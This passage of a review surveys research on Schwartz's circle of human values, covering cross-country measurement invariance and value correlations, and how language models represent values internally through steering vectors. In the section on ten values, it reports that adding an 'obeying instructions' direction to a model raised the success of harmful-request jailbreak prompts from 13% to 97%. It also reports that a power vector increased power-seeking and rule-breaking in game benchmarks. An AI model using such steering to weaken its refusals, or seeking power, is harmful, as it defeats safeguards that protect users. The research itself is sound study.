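For achievement among the school students, the reliability was .79 and the correlation between surveys was .61, so a little under half of the variance reflected real change. For tradition, the reliability was only .47 and the correlation was .66, so no real change was detectable. The .47 probably understates tradition's reliability, because its items cover subjects as different as religion and being content with what one has.

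Purely random noise would blur the circle, so finding it is evidence for the theory. But passing moods could also produce it. A student who felt adventurous during the first survey might have rated both stimulation and self-direction highly, then rated both lower in the second survey after the mood had passed. Bardi and colleagues found similar maps after adjusting for people's first scores, but they acknowledge that two surveys can't separate lasting change from fluctuation.

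Centring raises the same difficulty here as in a single survey, because it forced the changes in three of the samples to add up to zero. Bardi and colleagues correctly point out that the losses didn't have to fall on the opposite values. The Australian survey avoided centring by asking people to choose the most and least important values from sets of six, but this also measures each value only relative to the others. We therefore learn how people's priorities changed, but much less about whether people who came to want more power cared less about other people in absolute terms.

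It is also unclear whether the change in one value caused the change in another. The Australians who had experienced more major life events tended to change their values more (a correlation of .25), and an event can affect several values directly. A new baby, for instance, might make someone more concerned about safety and less keen on adventure, without the first change causing the second. Maio and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by randomly assigning students to conditions, but they measured only short-term changes in rankings. A stronger test would be to promote a single value in one group, then have that group and a control group rate all their values several months later.

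## Whether the structure is the same across groups

Suppose a system learns from Swiss surveys that people who care a lot about openness to change tend to care little about tradition. It can apply this to people in Ghana only if the survey questions measure the same values in both countries and those values correlate in about the same way. Psychologists have often tested whether questions measure the same values in different groups, a property they call measurement invariance. They have less often examined whether the correlations between values are also the same.

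### Three levels of measurement invariance

The usual test treats a person's answer to a question as

$$\text{answer} = \text{intercept} + \text{loading} \times \text{value} + \text{noise}$$

The loading is how much the answer rises when someone holds the value more strongly. The intercept is the typical answer of someone at a fixed reference level of the value. Researchers fit this model to several groups at once, force more and more of its parameters to be equal across groups, and check how much worse the fit becomes.

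Configural invariance means that the same items group together everywhere. For example, Schwartz's questionnaire measures tradition partly with an item about following the customs of one's family or religion. Configural invariance would fail if, in one country, this item grouped with items about cultural practices, but in another it grouped with items about obeying the law.

Metric invariance means that the loadings are also equal. One item used to measure security is the statement that it is important for one's country to protect itself against all threats. In a country with a hostile neighbour, someone who values security one point more might rate their agreement one point higher. On a remote island, they might rate it only a third of a point higher, so the item would be a weaker sign of how much an islander values security.

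Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts. Suppose that people in two countries care equally about not annoying others, but in one country everyone is expected to say that they never annoy anybody. Answers to an item about annoying others might be half a point higher there, and a researcher who compared averages would wrongly conclude that people there value conformity more.

Adding half a point to everyone's answer doesn't change any correlation, so a system can carry over relations between values from one country to another without scalar invariance. It does need configural and metric invariance, and the values must have similar correlations in both countries, which none of the three levels of invariance guarantees. Comparing two countries' averages requires all three levels. So does applying a prediction rule learned in one country to a person's raw answers in another, unless the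 system first subtracts each country's average answer.

### Tests of Schwartz's questionnaires

Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing Values Back In*, tested the 21 portraits of the European Social Survey on 39,596 people in 20 countries. When they analysed each country separately, they could distinguish only five to eight of the ten values. Of the 61 pairs of values they had to merge, 59 were neighbours on the circle. To analyse the countries together, they merged power with achievement, conformity with tradition, and universalism with benevolence, which left seven values.

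After Davidov and colleagues let a few items count towards a second value, the model had a CFI of .91, which didn't change when they required equal loadings. Requiring equal intercepts as well lowered it to .82, so scalar invariance failed. They also rejected a model that required the values to have the same covariances in every country, which had a CFI of .88. This was an early sign that the correlations might differ between countries, but it can't show this by itself, because covariances also depend on how much people vary.

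Averages could be compared fairly between some pairs of countries. For Denmark and Spain, Davidov and colleagues let the intercepts of five items differ and kept the rest equal (partial invariance). They estimated that Spaniards valued security 0.91 points more on the six-point scale, and that Danes valued hedonism 0.40 points more.

Longer questionnaires tend to show invariance across groups for more values. *A comparison of the invariance properties of the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21* (Cieciuch and Davidov, 2012) tested the 40-portrait and 21-portrait questionnaires in Germany and Poland. The longer version reached scalar invariance for every value except stimulation. This is partly because partial invariance requires only two items per value whose parameters are equal across groups, and a longer questionnaire is more likely to contain two such items.

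A similar test of the 19 narrower values covered 3,011 people in eight countries. Scalar invariance held across most of the countries for 10 of the values, but failed everywhere for tradition, humility and both kinds of conformity. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* then reanalysed the same data with a more lenient method, which allows small differences between countries as long as they average out to zero, and all 19 values passed.

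The result depends on how large a difference between intercepts the test allows. The researchers' main setting implies that 95% of these differences lie within about 0.2 points. They widened this to almost 0.3 for stimulation, achievement and humility, which had failed at the narrower limit. They acknowledge that both limits may be too wide. Countries' average scores on a value often differ by little more than that, so approximate invariance only weakly supports ranking countries.

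The structure doesn't always hold across groups. *Testing for Approximate Measurement Invariance of Human Values* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2018) applied a lenient test of whether values are measured the same way across countries to data from 274,447 people in the 15 countries that took part in all six rounds of the European Social Survey. Openness and self-enhancement passed in almost every round, but self-transcendence and conservation passed only in some of the countries.

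### Forty-nine cultural groups

*Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2022) is the broadest test, covering 53,472 people who answered the newest portrait questionnaire in one of 32 language versions. Most groups were convenience samples, and many were mostly young adults.

The four higher-order values had a reliability above .70 in every group. The 19 narrow values, measured with three items each, had an average reliability of .70. Fifteen of them passed .60 in at least 41 groups, but humility did so in only four. A system that relied on a single narrow value would therefore get much noisier information in some groups than in others.

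Schwartz and Cieciuch tested invariance separately for each higher-order value. The table shows the CFI as they required more of the model to be equal:

| Higher-order value | Same items (configural) | Same loadings (metric) | Same intercepts (scalar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | .953 | .947 | .877 |
| Openness to change | .941 | .930 | .823 |
| Conservation | .940 | .933 | .865 |
| Self-enhancement | .941 | .923 | .803 |

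They counted a level of invariance as holding if its extra requirements lowered the CFI by no more than .01 and changed other measures of fit only a little. They concluded that self-transcendence, openness and conservation had metric invariance, although openness slightly missed the CFI limit. Self-enhancement failed even the configural test on one measure of fit, but it came close to metric invariance after they allowed for two pairs of items with very similar wording, such as having ambitions and being successful. Scalar invariance clearly failed for all four.

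These tests modeled each higher-order value separately, so they cannot show whether power, for instance, has the same relation to universalism everywhere. The maps of all 19 values give better evidence on this. When Schwartz and Cieciuch combined the groups with equal weight, the values fell in exactly the theoretical order. By then the theory placed universalism next to humility and benevolence next to self-direction, the arrangement in the 2012 data that had contradicted the earlier version.

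They then compared each group's map with the combined one, using a measure on which 1 is a perfect match. All 49 groups scored above .90 on the axis that contrasts social values (self-transcendence and conservation) with personal ones (openness and self-enhancement). The other axis contrasts growth values (openness and self-transcendence) with self-protection values (self-enhancement and conservation). 40 groups scored above .90 on it, while Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines scored below .85. The match on this growth axis tended to be closer in groups with a higher score on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy (a correlation of .48).

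### Correlations that change sign

Maps can look alike even when the correlations behind them differ, so Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz (2018), in *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World*, looked at the correlations themselves. They calculated them within each of 376 samples from 104 countries, with about 466,000 people in total and three different questionnaires:

| Pair of higher-order values | Average correlation | Range across samples |
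|---|---|---|
| Openness and conservation | −.73 | −.86 to −.45 |
| Self-transcendence and self-enhancement | −.56 | −.76 to −.26 |
| Openness and self-transcendence | −.41 | −.72 to .08 (with the pair below) |
| Conservation and self-enhancement | −.41 | −.72 to .08 (with the pair above) |
| Openness and self-enhancement | .09 | −.36 to .60 |
| Conservation and self-transcendence | .08 | −.45 to .55 |

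Most of these correlations are negative because the scores are centred. By the formula in the previous section, four centred scores with equal variances correlate at −.33 on average, and the six averages in the table have a mean of −.32. The −.41 between openness and self-transcendence is only slightly more negative than we'd expect if the two values were unrelated, while the .09 between openness and self-enhancement is well above −.33. When Rudnev and colleagues repeated the analysis without centring, almost all the correlations became positive, but their order was similar.

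Opposed values were related as the theory predicts in every sample, but the relations between neighboring values on the circle varied by country, which is a problem for transfer. In the 2012 round of the European Social Survey, openness and self-enhancement correlated positively in 14 of 29 countries and negatively or not at all in the rest. Rudnev (2018), in *Relations between values vary with economic development*, reports a negative correlation in France and a strongly positive one in Slovakia. Learning that someone loves novelty should therefore raise our guess about how much they value success and power if they are Slovak, and lower it if they are French.

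National income alone explained up to 40% of the differences between samples in some of the correlations between values. In countries one standard deviation richer than average, the correlation between openness and self-transcendence was about .09 higher, and the one between conservation and self-transcendence was about .09 lower. In poorer countries, values came closer to forming a single line, with social values at one end and personal values at the other. The correlations between opposed values hardly changed with income.

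*The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries* (Strack and Dobewall, 2012) measured how close Europe comes to this single line. For each of 98 national samples from 33 countries, it divided the variance in the 21 portraits among three sources: a general tendency to agree, the contrast between social and personal values, and the contrast between growth and self-protection. This last contrast accounted for 22% of the variance in Austria in 2002 but only 2% in Turkey in 2008. It accounted for less than 5% in nine samples, all from Hungary, Romania, Slovakia, Turkey or Ukraine. Its share correlated .76 with an index of development that included income, internet access and the number of women in parliament.

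The method may exaggerate the difference. Strack and Dobewall fixed in advance how strongly each portrait should reflect each contrast, based on the pattern across Europe as a whole. If Turks' values varied along a second dimension in a different direction from the European one, the method would capture only part of that variation and give a low figure.

A meta-analysis that didn't sort samples by wealth found the same flattened shape. Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012), in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, collected 318 tables of correlations among the ten values, covering 251,239 people in 65 countries. They grouped the tables by computer into eight clusters with similar correlations, then fitted a circle to each, allowing uneven gaps between values.

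Three clusters, with 151 of the 318 tables, fitted well and had nearly the right order. Two clusters, with 79 tables, clearly failed. In both, openness and self-enhancement values bunched together on one side, and conservation and self-transcendence values on the other. One of these clusters came almost entirely from the European Social Survey, mostly from its Eastern European countries. The other mixed many regions and included nearly all the tables from sub-Saharan Africa.

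Region can't fully explain this, because other Eastern European tables fell into a cluster closer to the theoretical order. The choice of questionnaire, the survey's procedures and the respondents' age also affected the correlations. In one small cluster, where most studies used Schwartz's older survey of abstract words, even opposite values had an estimated correlation of .62. Steinmetz and colleagues suspect that these respondents tended to rate everything highly. The researchers also had to assume measurement invariance, because they had only total scores for each value.

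### Culture and economics in 99 countries

Correlations between domains also differ across countries. In the United States, people with traditional views on sexuality and family tend to favour free markets. Many psychologists have explained this by a need for security and certainty that attracts people to both familiar customs and the existing economic order. If so, the pattern should appear nearly everywhere.

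Malka, Lelkes and Soto (2017), in *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?*, checked this in World Values Survey data on 325,802 people in 99 countries, collected between 1989 and 2014. They scored all the attitudes so that higher numbers were more right-wing. The last two columns give the share of countries with a statistically significant correlation in each direction:

| Cultural attitude | Economic attitude | Average correlation | Positive | Negative |
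|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual morality | Social welfare | −.027 | 15% | 38% |
| Sexual morality | Business ownership | −.023 | 21% | 35% |
| Immigration | Social welfare | −.046 | 11% | 47% |
| Immigration | Business ownership | −.058 | 7% | 58% |
| Women's role at work | Social welfare | −.013 | 12% | 37% |
| Women's role at work | Business ownership | −.023 | 8% | 34% |

For every pair, more countries had a negative correlation than a positive one. Malka and colleagues suggest that a need for security often leads people to want the protection of both traditional norms and a government that looks after them. Lower social class has a similar effect. They think the American pattern arises when parties and the media present traditional culture and free markets as a package. People who follow politics closely hear this message most, which may explain why the positive correlation in the United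 States appears mainly among them. The structure of attitudes can therefore differ between people in the same city.

All of these correlations are very weak, partly because the measures are noisy. Each attitude score came from only one or two questions. The two questions about welfare correlated .22 with each other, which implies a reliability of about .36 for the combined score. Correcting for noise in both measures would change the first correlation in the table from −.03 to about −.06. In most countries, then, a person's views on sexual morality are almost no help in predicting their views on welfare. A system that had learned the American pattern would make confident but unfounded guesses about people's economic views in these countries.

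The values that distinguish parties' voters also depend on what the parties are arguing about. Davidov and colleagues describe research on the 1988 Israeli election, when parties fought over religious practice and secular freedom. Tradition and self-direction best separated the parties' supporters. In Italy in 2001, where the left campaigned on social welfare and the right on markets and security, universalism and benevolence mattered on the left, and security and power on the right.

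### Values, schooling or answering habits

The flatter circle in poorer countries could come from how people there answer questionnaires. Someone who ticks "like me" for every portrait reveals little about which values they put first. Strack and Dobewall found some support for this explanation. The tendency to agree accounted for 12% of the variance in Belgium in 2006 and 32% in Turkey in 2008, and the growth contrast was smaller where this tendency was larger (a correlation of −.71).

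That explanation does not easily account for the other contrast, between social and personal values. Indiscriminate agreement, careless answers and confusion about the questions should all hide this contrast too. But its share of the variance was almost unrelated to the tendency to agree (−.01) and was slightly larger in less developed countries. Rudnev and colleagues also report that the link with income appeared with three questionnaires, with or without centring. They conclude that the relations between values really differ and that faulty measurement is an unlikely cause. All three questionnaires use rating scales and come from Schwartz's theory, so they could share some faults, but it is hard to see how a general answering habit would weaken one contrast and not the other.

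More schooling doesn't seem to explain the fuller circle in rich countries either. Among countries with similar incomes, values came closer to a single line in those with more years of schooling. Rudnev and colleagues suggest that schools may teach children to see concern for others and self-interest as opposites. They also warn that income and schooling are correlated across countries, so the analysis may not have separated their effects properly. These are national averages, so we can't infer from them how a person's education affects the structure of their values.

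Their preferred explanation for the effect of income is that people who struggle to meet basic needs concentrate on security, while prosperity lets more people pursue growth in different ways. This fits the results, but wealth is correlated with many other national characteristics. For example, several of the European countries with the flattest circles were also under communist rule.

### Does failed invariance matter?

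Some researchers think the debate gives too much weight to tests of invariance. One of them is Christian Welzel, who drew the two-axis map of countries with Inglehart. In 2021, he and his colleagues argued that measures often fail these tests for a harmless reason. If nearly everyone in a country gives the highest possible answer to several questions, the answers have little room to vary together, so their correlations drop even if people understand the questions exactly as people elsewhere do. They also found that measures that failed the tests could still relate to other national characteristics, such as democracy, in the way theory predicts, and took this as evidence that the failures mattered little.

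Bart Meuleman and colleagues replied in 2022 that statisticians already have methods for answers that crowd at one end of a scale. They also objected that comparing national averages with levels of democracy assumes that the averages are comparable, which is the point in dispute. For example, if people in democracies felt freer to tell an interviewer that they tolerate homosexuality, measured tolerance would rise with democracy even if actual tolerance did not.

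Meuleman's side has the better argument about averages, because a bias that varies with democracy or wealth would produce the same correlations that Welzel's side finds reassuring. The dispute matters less for inferring one value from another. If answers cluster at the top of the scale, they give less information about the people who gave them, whether or not those people understood the question in the usual way. Either way, a system would have to learn the weaker relation between values from local data.

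### Differences within countries

Most of the variation in values is among people in the same country. The split can be roughly estimated from Strack and Dobewall's figures. They scored people on scales with a standard deviation of about 1 across all respondents. The averages of the 98 national samples had a standard deviation of 0.42 on the growth axis and 0.17 on the social–personal axis. Squaring these gives the share of variance between samples, about 18% for growth and 3% for social–personal, and the rest is within countries.

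Some of the within-country share is noise, which mostly cancels out in national averages. But scalar invariance failed for this questionnaire, so part of the 18% may reflect differences in how people in different countries use the questions. For comparison, country accounted for about 6% of the variance in the 15 European attitudes that Suchecki and Florès studied.

People within a country can also differ in how their values fit together. Rudnev and colleagues describe an earlier analysis that sorted Europeans into five types by their priorities. Four types, with about 80% of the people, lay along the line from social to personal values. The fifth type, with the remaining 20%, valued both openness and self-transcendence highly. It was much more common in richer countries, and some poorer countries had no respondents of this type. A country's correlations therefore partly reflect its mix of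 types. Where the fifth type is rare, a system that has learned the local pattern will tend to predict that people who love new experiences care less about strangers, and it will be wrong about the few who care a great deal about both.

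## How language models arrange values internally

The circle of values describes differences between people. A single language model isn't a group whose members can be compared, so researchers look at its internal activity instead. They find a value vector for each value, then check whether compatible values have similar vectors and conflicting values have opposed ones.

### From responses to a value vector

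Abootorabi and colleagues extracted vectors for Schwartz's 19 values and an added "objectivity" value, which they place between tolerance and freedom of thought. Nearly all of their 26,428 examples come from Touché, a collection of arguments that people had labeled with the values behind them. The researchers turned each argument's conclusion into a question and used the supporting reason as the answer that expresses the value. A language model then wrote a second answer meant to be neutral about that value.

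To take an invented example, the question might be whether a city should ban cars from its centre. "Children could walk to school safely" expresses personal security. "The buses couldn't carry the extra passengers" doesn't. The researchers feed the model about 180 such questions for each value, once with each answer, and record the activity in one layer. They choose the layer where the two kinds of answer are easiest to tell apart. In the simplest method, the vector for value $b$ is the average difference:

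$$v_b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[a(q_i, y_i^{+}) - a(q_i, y_i^{-})\right]$$

Here $a$ is the model's activity, $q_i$ is a question, and $y_i^{+}$ and $y_i^{-}$ are the answers with and without the value. What the two answers share, such as the subject of traffic, mostly cancels out, but any consistent difference between them remains, even if it is unrelated to the value. In this dataset, people wrote most of the answers that express a value, and those answers support the conclusion. A language model wrote the others, which mostly argue against the conclusion. The vector for security could therefore partly represent human writing or agreement.

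Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, used the model's own answers instead. They gave it 26,334 questions that real users had asked chatbots, and GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers into two groups by whether they expressed a given value. This removes the difference between human and machine writing. But the two groups are answers to different questions, so the vector for security may partly reflect the subjects on which security tends to come up.

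### Comparing the vectors with the circle

Researchers usually measure how similar two vectors are by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Before calculating it, Abootorabi and colleagues subtract the average of all 20 vectors from each one. This removes whatever the vectors share, such as a contrast between human and machine writing, and would also remove a general direction for goodness if the model has one. Like centring people's ratings, subtracting the average creates some opposition by itself, pushing the average cosine to about −1/19. A negative cosine between power and tolerance is therefore weak evidence that the model represents them as opposed.

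The theoretical circle has 20 evenly spaced values, so two values $k$ steps apart should have a cosine of $\cos(18° \times k)$. This is .95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. The researchers then calculate the rank correlation between the expected and actual cosines of all 190 pairs. A score of 1 means the pairs come in exactly the predicted order of similarity.

They compared two families of steering method. One family averages differences in activity, as described above, or builds on such differences. The other adjusts a vector by trial and error until adding it makes the model choose the desired answer. The table shows the rank correlations for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, before and after instruction tuning (further training to follow requests), and for an untuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

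| Method | Basis of the vector | Qwen, untuned | Qwen, tuned | Llama, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | Differences in activity | .51 | .33 | .42 |
| CAA | Differences in activity | .46 | .24 | .50 |
| SphericalSteer | Differences in activity | .40 | .20 | .49 |
| ODESteer | Differences in activity | .27 | .21 | .31 |
| None | Average activity for each value | .22 | .13 | .24 |
| BiPO | Effect on answers | .12 | −.01 | .11 |
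| OPT | Effect on answers | .11 | .06 | −.05 |
| COLD-Steer | Effect on answers | .03 | −.06 | −.04 |

None of the correlations for the methods based on answers differs significantly from zero. Many different directions can push a model towards the right answer, and most needn't resemble the model's own representation of the value. These methods still worked on the value they targeted, raising the share of answers that fit it by 6 to 10 percentage points in the untuned Qwen, compared with 9 to 12 for the other family of methods. So a vector can steer a model well on one value without showing how that value relates to the rest.

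The best correlation, .51, shows a real but loose resemblance to the circle. Abootorabi and colleagues report a p-value below 10⁻¹³ for it, but they treat the 190 pairs as independent, even though each vector appears in 19 of them. The replications are better evidence, with correlations for SAS of .45 on entirely new examples and .44 after a language model reworded every question and answer.

Some of the resemblance may come from how people labelled the arguments. They could mark several values in one argument, and probably often marked neighbouring values together. The vectors for those values would then be similar because they were based on similar examples. When the researchers used arguments with a single label wherever they could, which was about half the time, the correlation for SAS fell from .51 to .31, and the correlation without steering fell from .22 to .12. Abootorabi and colleagues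 think the drop partly reflects the different mix of examples, and both explanations could be right.

Larger models tend to fit the circle better. With CAA, the correlation rose from .25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to .46 in the 9-billion-parameter version. Comparisons between model families are less reliable. The researchers report two different correlations for the same Llama model and method, .50 in their comparison of methods and .37 in their comparison of models. This gap is larger than many of the differences between families.

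### Steering one value and testing the others

Abootorabi and colleagues tested whether steering the model towards one value also strengthens compatible ones. They steered it towards each of 20 values in turn and measured how often it chose the answers that fit each of the other 19. In the resulting 20-by-20 table, each cell shows how much steering towards the row's value changed the model's choices on the column's value.

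Some vectors have strong effects on everything, and some values are easy to raise whatever the vector. To remove both influences, the researchers subtracted the average of each row and each column. They then multiplied each remaining figure by the cosine that the circle predicts for that pair and averaged the products:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{380}\sum_{A \neq B} T_{\text{res}}[A,B]\,\cos(18° \times k_{AB})$$

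Here $T_{\text{res}}[A,B]$ is what remains of the effect of steering towards $A$ on value $B$, and $k_{AB}$ is the number of steps between the two values. The score is high if steering helps nearby values more than average and distant values less. It was clearly positive for the methods based on activity and close to zero for those based on answers. A second measure ignores the size of the effects and measures how steadily transfer declines with distance around the circle, with 1 for a perfect decline. The methods based on activity scored between .33 and .83 on Qwen and between .43 and .99 on Llama. The methods based on answers scored at most .20 on Qwen and below zero on Llama.

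Abootorabi and colleagues describe this as lifting compatible values and suppressing opposing ones, but the test subtracts the average change over all values, so it can only show relative effects. Suppose that steering towards caring raises the choice of tolerant answers by 12 points and of power-seeking answers by 4, and that the average rise over all values is 8. After the subtraction, tolerance has +4 and power has −4, although the model chose power-seeking answers more often than before. This could easily happen here, because if the vectors partly represent agreeing with the conclusion, any of them could raise every value at once. The table before subtraction would show whether opposing values fell.

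Each value had only about 20 held-out questions, so one changed answer moves a cell by about 5 points. Averaging many cells reduces this noise, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the result for any single pair. The pattern is partly to be expected, because adding one of two nearly parallel vectors is almost the same as adding the other. The test confirms that the directions affect behaviour in the way their angles imply, which was not guaranteed, but it does not show whether the effects of training a model on one value would spread to others in the same way.

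### Two components among ten values

Han and colleagues looked for a circular arrangement of Schwartz's original ten values in language models. For each value, they extracted one vector from the model's ordinary answers and another from answers it gave when instructed to prioritise that value. They then found the direction that best represents what the two vectors share. In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two principal components accounted for 72.5% of the variance among the ten shared directions.

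Ten unrelated directions would give about 22%, so the directions lie close to a plane. The 72.5% is more like the fit of a map of values than the percentages from questionnaires, because it describes how ten values differ from one another in one model, while the questionnaire percentages describe how people differ. It doesn't show how well a model's commitment to one value would predict its commitment to another.

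Ten points near a plane don't necessarily form a circle, so Han and colleagues rotated and rescaled their map to match Schwartz's as closely as possible. For the four higher-order values, the match accounted for 60% to 70% of the variation in position. For all ten values, the match was significantly better than for random arrangements. This second result is more convincing, because four groups can fairly easily be rotated to match roughly by chance.

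Subtracting the ordinary vector from the instructed one left a similar direction for all ten values, rather than directions arranged in a circle. This shared direction seems to represent obeying instructions. On one test of prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests, adding it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised the prompts' success rate from 13% to 97%. Much of what the instructed vectors had in common was therefore unrelated to any particular value. This is a good reason to remove the shared part before comparing vectors, and not to assume that it is a general sense of goodness.

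The same study found some evidence that opposed values can move in opposite directions in absolute terms. On MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of unethical behaviour in text-based games, adding the vector for power made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct seek power and break moral rules more often. Adding the vector for benevolence reduced both. This is only one pair of values, but the test is very different from the questionnaires and labelled arguments used in most of this research.

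### Directions for moral foundations

If goals and moral judgements depended on the same few dimensions, shifting a model's activity along the direction for a moral foundation should also change its answers about goals. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, using 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, half of them instruction-tuned. For each of the five original foundations, they collected about 200 one-sentence scenarios, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a play. They compared each model's activity on these scenarios with its activity on scenarios about breaking social conventions or violating other foundations.

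The resulting directions identified Reddit posts that people had labelled with the same foundation, but not very accurately. The best untuned model averaged .66 on a scale where .5 is chance and 1 means that every labelled post scores above every comparison post. Adding the directions changed the models' answers to a moral questionnaire much more consistently. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, increasing the strength of the added direction steadily moved the answers the intended way.

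To test across domains, Yu and colleagues steered models along the direction from authority to care. They predicted that this would raise universalism and benevolence on Schwartz's questionnaire and lower tradition and conformity. Across 14 models, scores for those four values and the two higher-order values they belong to moved as predicted in 64 of 84 cases (76%). All six scores moved as predicted in eight models, but none did in an untuned Mistral.

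These six results are not independent, because the higher-order scores include the narrower ones. The researchers also centred the answers, so a rise in universalism and benevolence would automatically lower the scores for other values. The effects were also small. Judging from their figures, no score moved by more than about a quarter of a point on the six-point scale within the range of steering strengths tested.

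The models' political answers matched the human pattern less well. In people, valuing authority goes with conservatism, so steering towards care should make a model describe itself as more liberal. Only four models did so, while six moved towards conservatism and four hardly moved. Yu and colleagues suggest that a single question is noisy and that instruction tuning teaches models not to state political views. Instruction tuning can't explain the results for the untuned models, four of which moved towards conservatism.

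The arrangement of the foundations also differed from what moral psychologists would expect, which is care and fairness close together and loyalty, authority and purity in a separate group. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models, but fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12, and purity was far from every other foundation in 12. Abootorabi and colleagues report that vectors for foundations in the same group are more similar than vectors for foundations in different groups. But six of their seven same-group pairs come from the group with loyalty and authority, so that result may depend little on how similar care and fairness are.

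Yu and colleagues take the separate directions as evidence that morality has several foundations, rather than resting only on perceived harm. This conclusion seems too strong. Scenarios about disloyalty and scenarios about disgusting behaviour describe different things, so a model would probably have separate directions for them even if people condemned both because they seemed harmful.

Their results also complicate Abootorabi and colleagues' finding, based on tuned and untuned versions of one model, that instruction tuning weakens the circle. Tuning made care easier to distinguish in the smaller Llama and purity easier in Mistral, but it made all five foundations harder to distinguish in the smallest Qwen2.5. The effect probably depends on how each developer tunes its models.

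### Evidence against a human-like structure

In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how changing one of a language model's values affects the others. They drew causal graphs, which have an arrow from one value to another if changing the first changes the second. To build the graphs, they had models answer questionnaires while playing different roles, and altered individual features of the models' activity. According to Abootorabi and colleagues, the models' graphs differed from human ones but still helped the researchers steer values with fewer side effects.

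This doesn't contradict the evidence for a circle, because two values can have similar directions without an arrow between them. There is also little experimental evidence about how changing one value affects others in people, so any human graph is uncertain. A graph measured on the model is more useful for predicting side effects than one borrowed from psychology.

*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren et al., 2026) compared the priorities of 12 models with those of 35 people. Each model and person did a Q-sort, which meant sorting the same 140 moral statements into nine columns, from lowest to highest priority, with a fixed number of places in each column. The people's answers reflected three main viewpoints. The researchers gave each statement a position based on its place in those viewpoints and, for each model, a second position based on how its place varied when that model repeated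 the task ten times. If a model arranged values as people do, statements that were close together for people would also be close together for the model. The rank correlation between the two sets of distances never exceeded .18 and was slightly negative for some models.

This result is weaker evidence against a human-like structure than it looks, because the human positions come from differences between people with different outlooks, while a model's positions come from random variation between its own attempts. Two Qwen models gave exactly the same order every time, which left no variation to analyse. Zheng and colleagues made a simpler and more informative comparison between each model's average ranking and the human viewpoint it matched best. The correlation was typically .14 and at most .33, so the models' priorities in this task were unlike those of the people in the sample. They may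 not have been stable priorities at all, since when the researchers reworded the instructions, GPT-5.1's average rankings correlated only .10 or .30 with its original ones, depending on how much randomness they allowed.

### Having values or knowing about them

If values form a circle in a model's activity, the model may have priorities organised like a person's, or it may only have learned how people write about values. Coelho and colleagues found a similar circle when they asked people which values were close in meaning, so a model could get the circle from learning what the words mean, without having any preferences.

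Language models have knowledge of which values are similar and which are opposed. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) had 20 models read 1,000 short Russian texts and name which of Schwartz's ten values each text expressed most clearly. The models chose the reference answer 68% of the time and included it in their top three 89% of the time. Of their wrong answers, 51% were neighbours of the right value on Schwartz's circle and 6% were its opposite. If the errors had been random, with each model wrongly choosing each value as often as it actually did, the expected figures would have been 24% and 11%.

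The errors were also asymmetric, which a circle can't represent. Models mistook universalism for benevolence in 30% of the texts about universalism, but made the reverse mistake only 3% of the time. Chetvergov and colleagues found that the models tended to read demands for fair treatment of everyone as kindness between individuals. The reference answers are uncertain, since two other language models chose them and human annotators agreed with them 78% of the time. The task was to identify what a text expresses, so it measures understanding rather than what the model would prioritise.

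Giving a system the order of the circle may add little if it already recognises the values separately. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, trained a small model to detect the 19 values in sentences, then adjusted its output to favour neighbouring values and discourage opposed ones. The adjusted answers fitted the circle slightly better, as we'd expect from the adjustment, but were no more accurate. Only about 6% of the test sentences expressed more than one value, so one value could rarely help in detecting another. Describing the circle to a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, didn't improve its accuracy either.

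The way researchers extract the vectors also supports the explanation that models know about values. Abootorabi and colleagues fed their models answers that people and another model had written, so the resulting vectors reflect how a model processes text that expresses a value, whoever holds it. The circle was also clearer in the untuned Qwen than in the tuned one. An untuned model continues text in the voice of almost any writer, so there is less reason to think it has priorities of its own than there is for a chatbot.

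Steering shows that these directions affect the models' answers. But a novelist who knows how ambitious people behave can write a convincing ambitious character without being ambitious. Adding the vector for power may similarly make a model write as a power-seeking person would, including that person's lack of interest in equality.

We would have better evidence that models have human-like values if many models, without steering or assigned roles, differed in their priorities along the same circle as people. That would require models to differ substantially, but *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), which surveyed 106 models, finds that advanced models share a core set of values and do not reflect the diversity of human values.

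## What training a model on one value does to the others

Steering lasts only while the researcher keeps adding the value vector, whereas training changes the model itself. Researchers have to train a model on one value and measure the others to find out how training affects them.

Liu and colleagues did this with values from the constitution Anthropic wrote to describe how its Claude models should behave. Another team had already split the document into 211 instructions. Liu and colleagues kept those that a reader could recognise in a single reply and that had a clear opposite, then removed duplicates. The remaining 66 values are much narrower than Schwartz's, and include giving honest feedback on creative work, avoiding padding, keeping political opinions private and preferring reversible actions over irreversible ones. The researchers excluded the gravest prohibitions, such as never helping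 to make biological weapons, because models would probably refuse to write examples that violate them.

### Training on one value at a time

The researchers trained models in two ways, with DPO and with fine-tuning on examples. For DPO, they took preference pairs from six public datasets and had a language model judge which response in each pair better served each value. This produced 4,000 pairs for each of 49 of the 66 values, and no pair was used for more than one value. For fine-tuning, a language model wrote 5,000 example conversations for each of the 66 values. They applied both methods to a smaller and a larger model from each of two open families, Olmo-3 and Qwen-3, producing 460 trained models.

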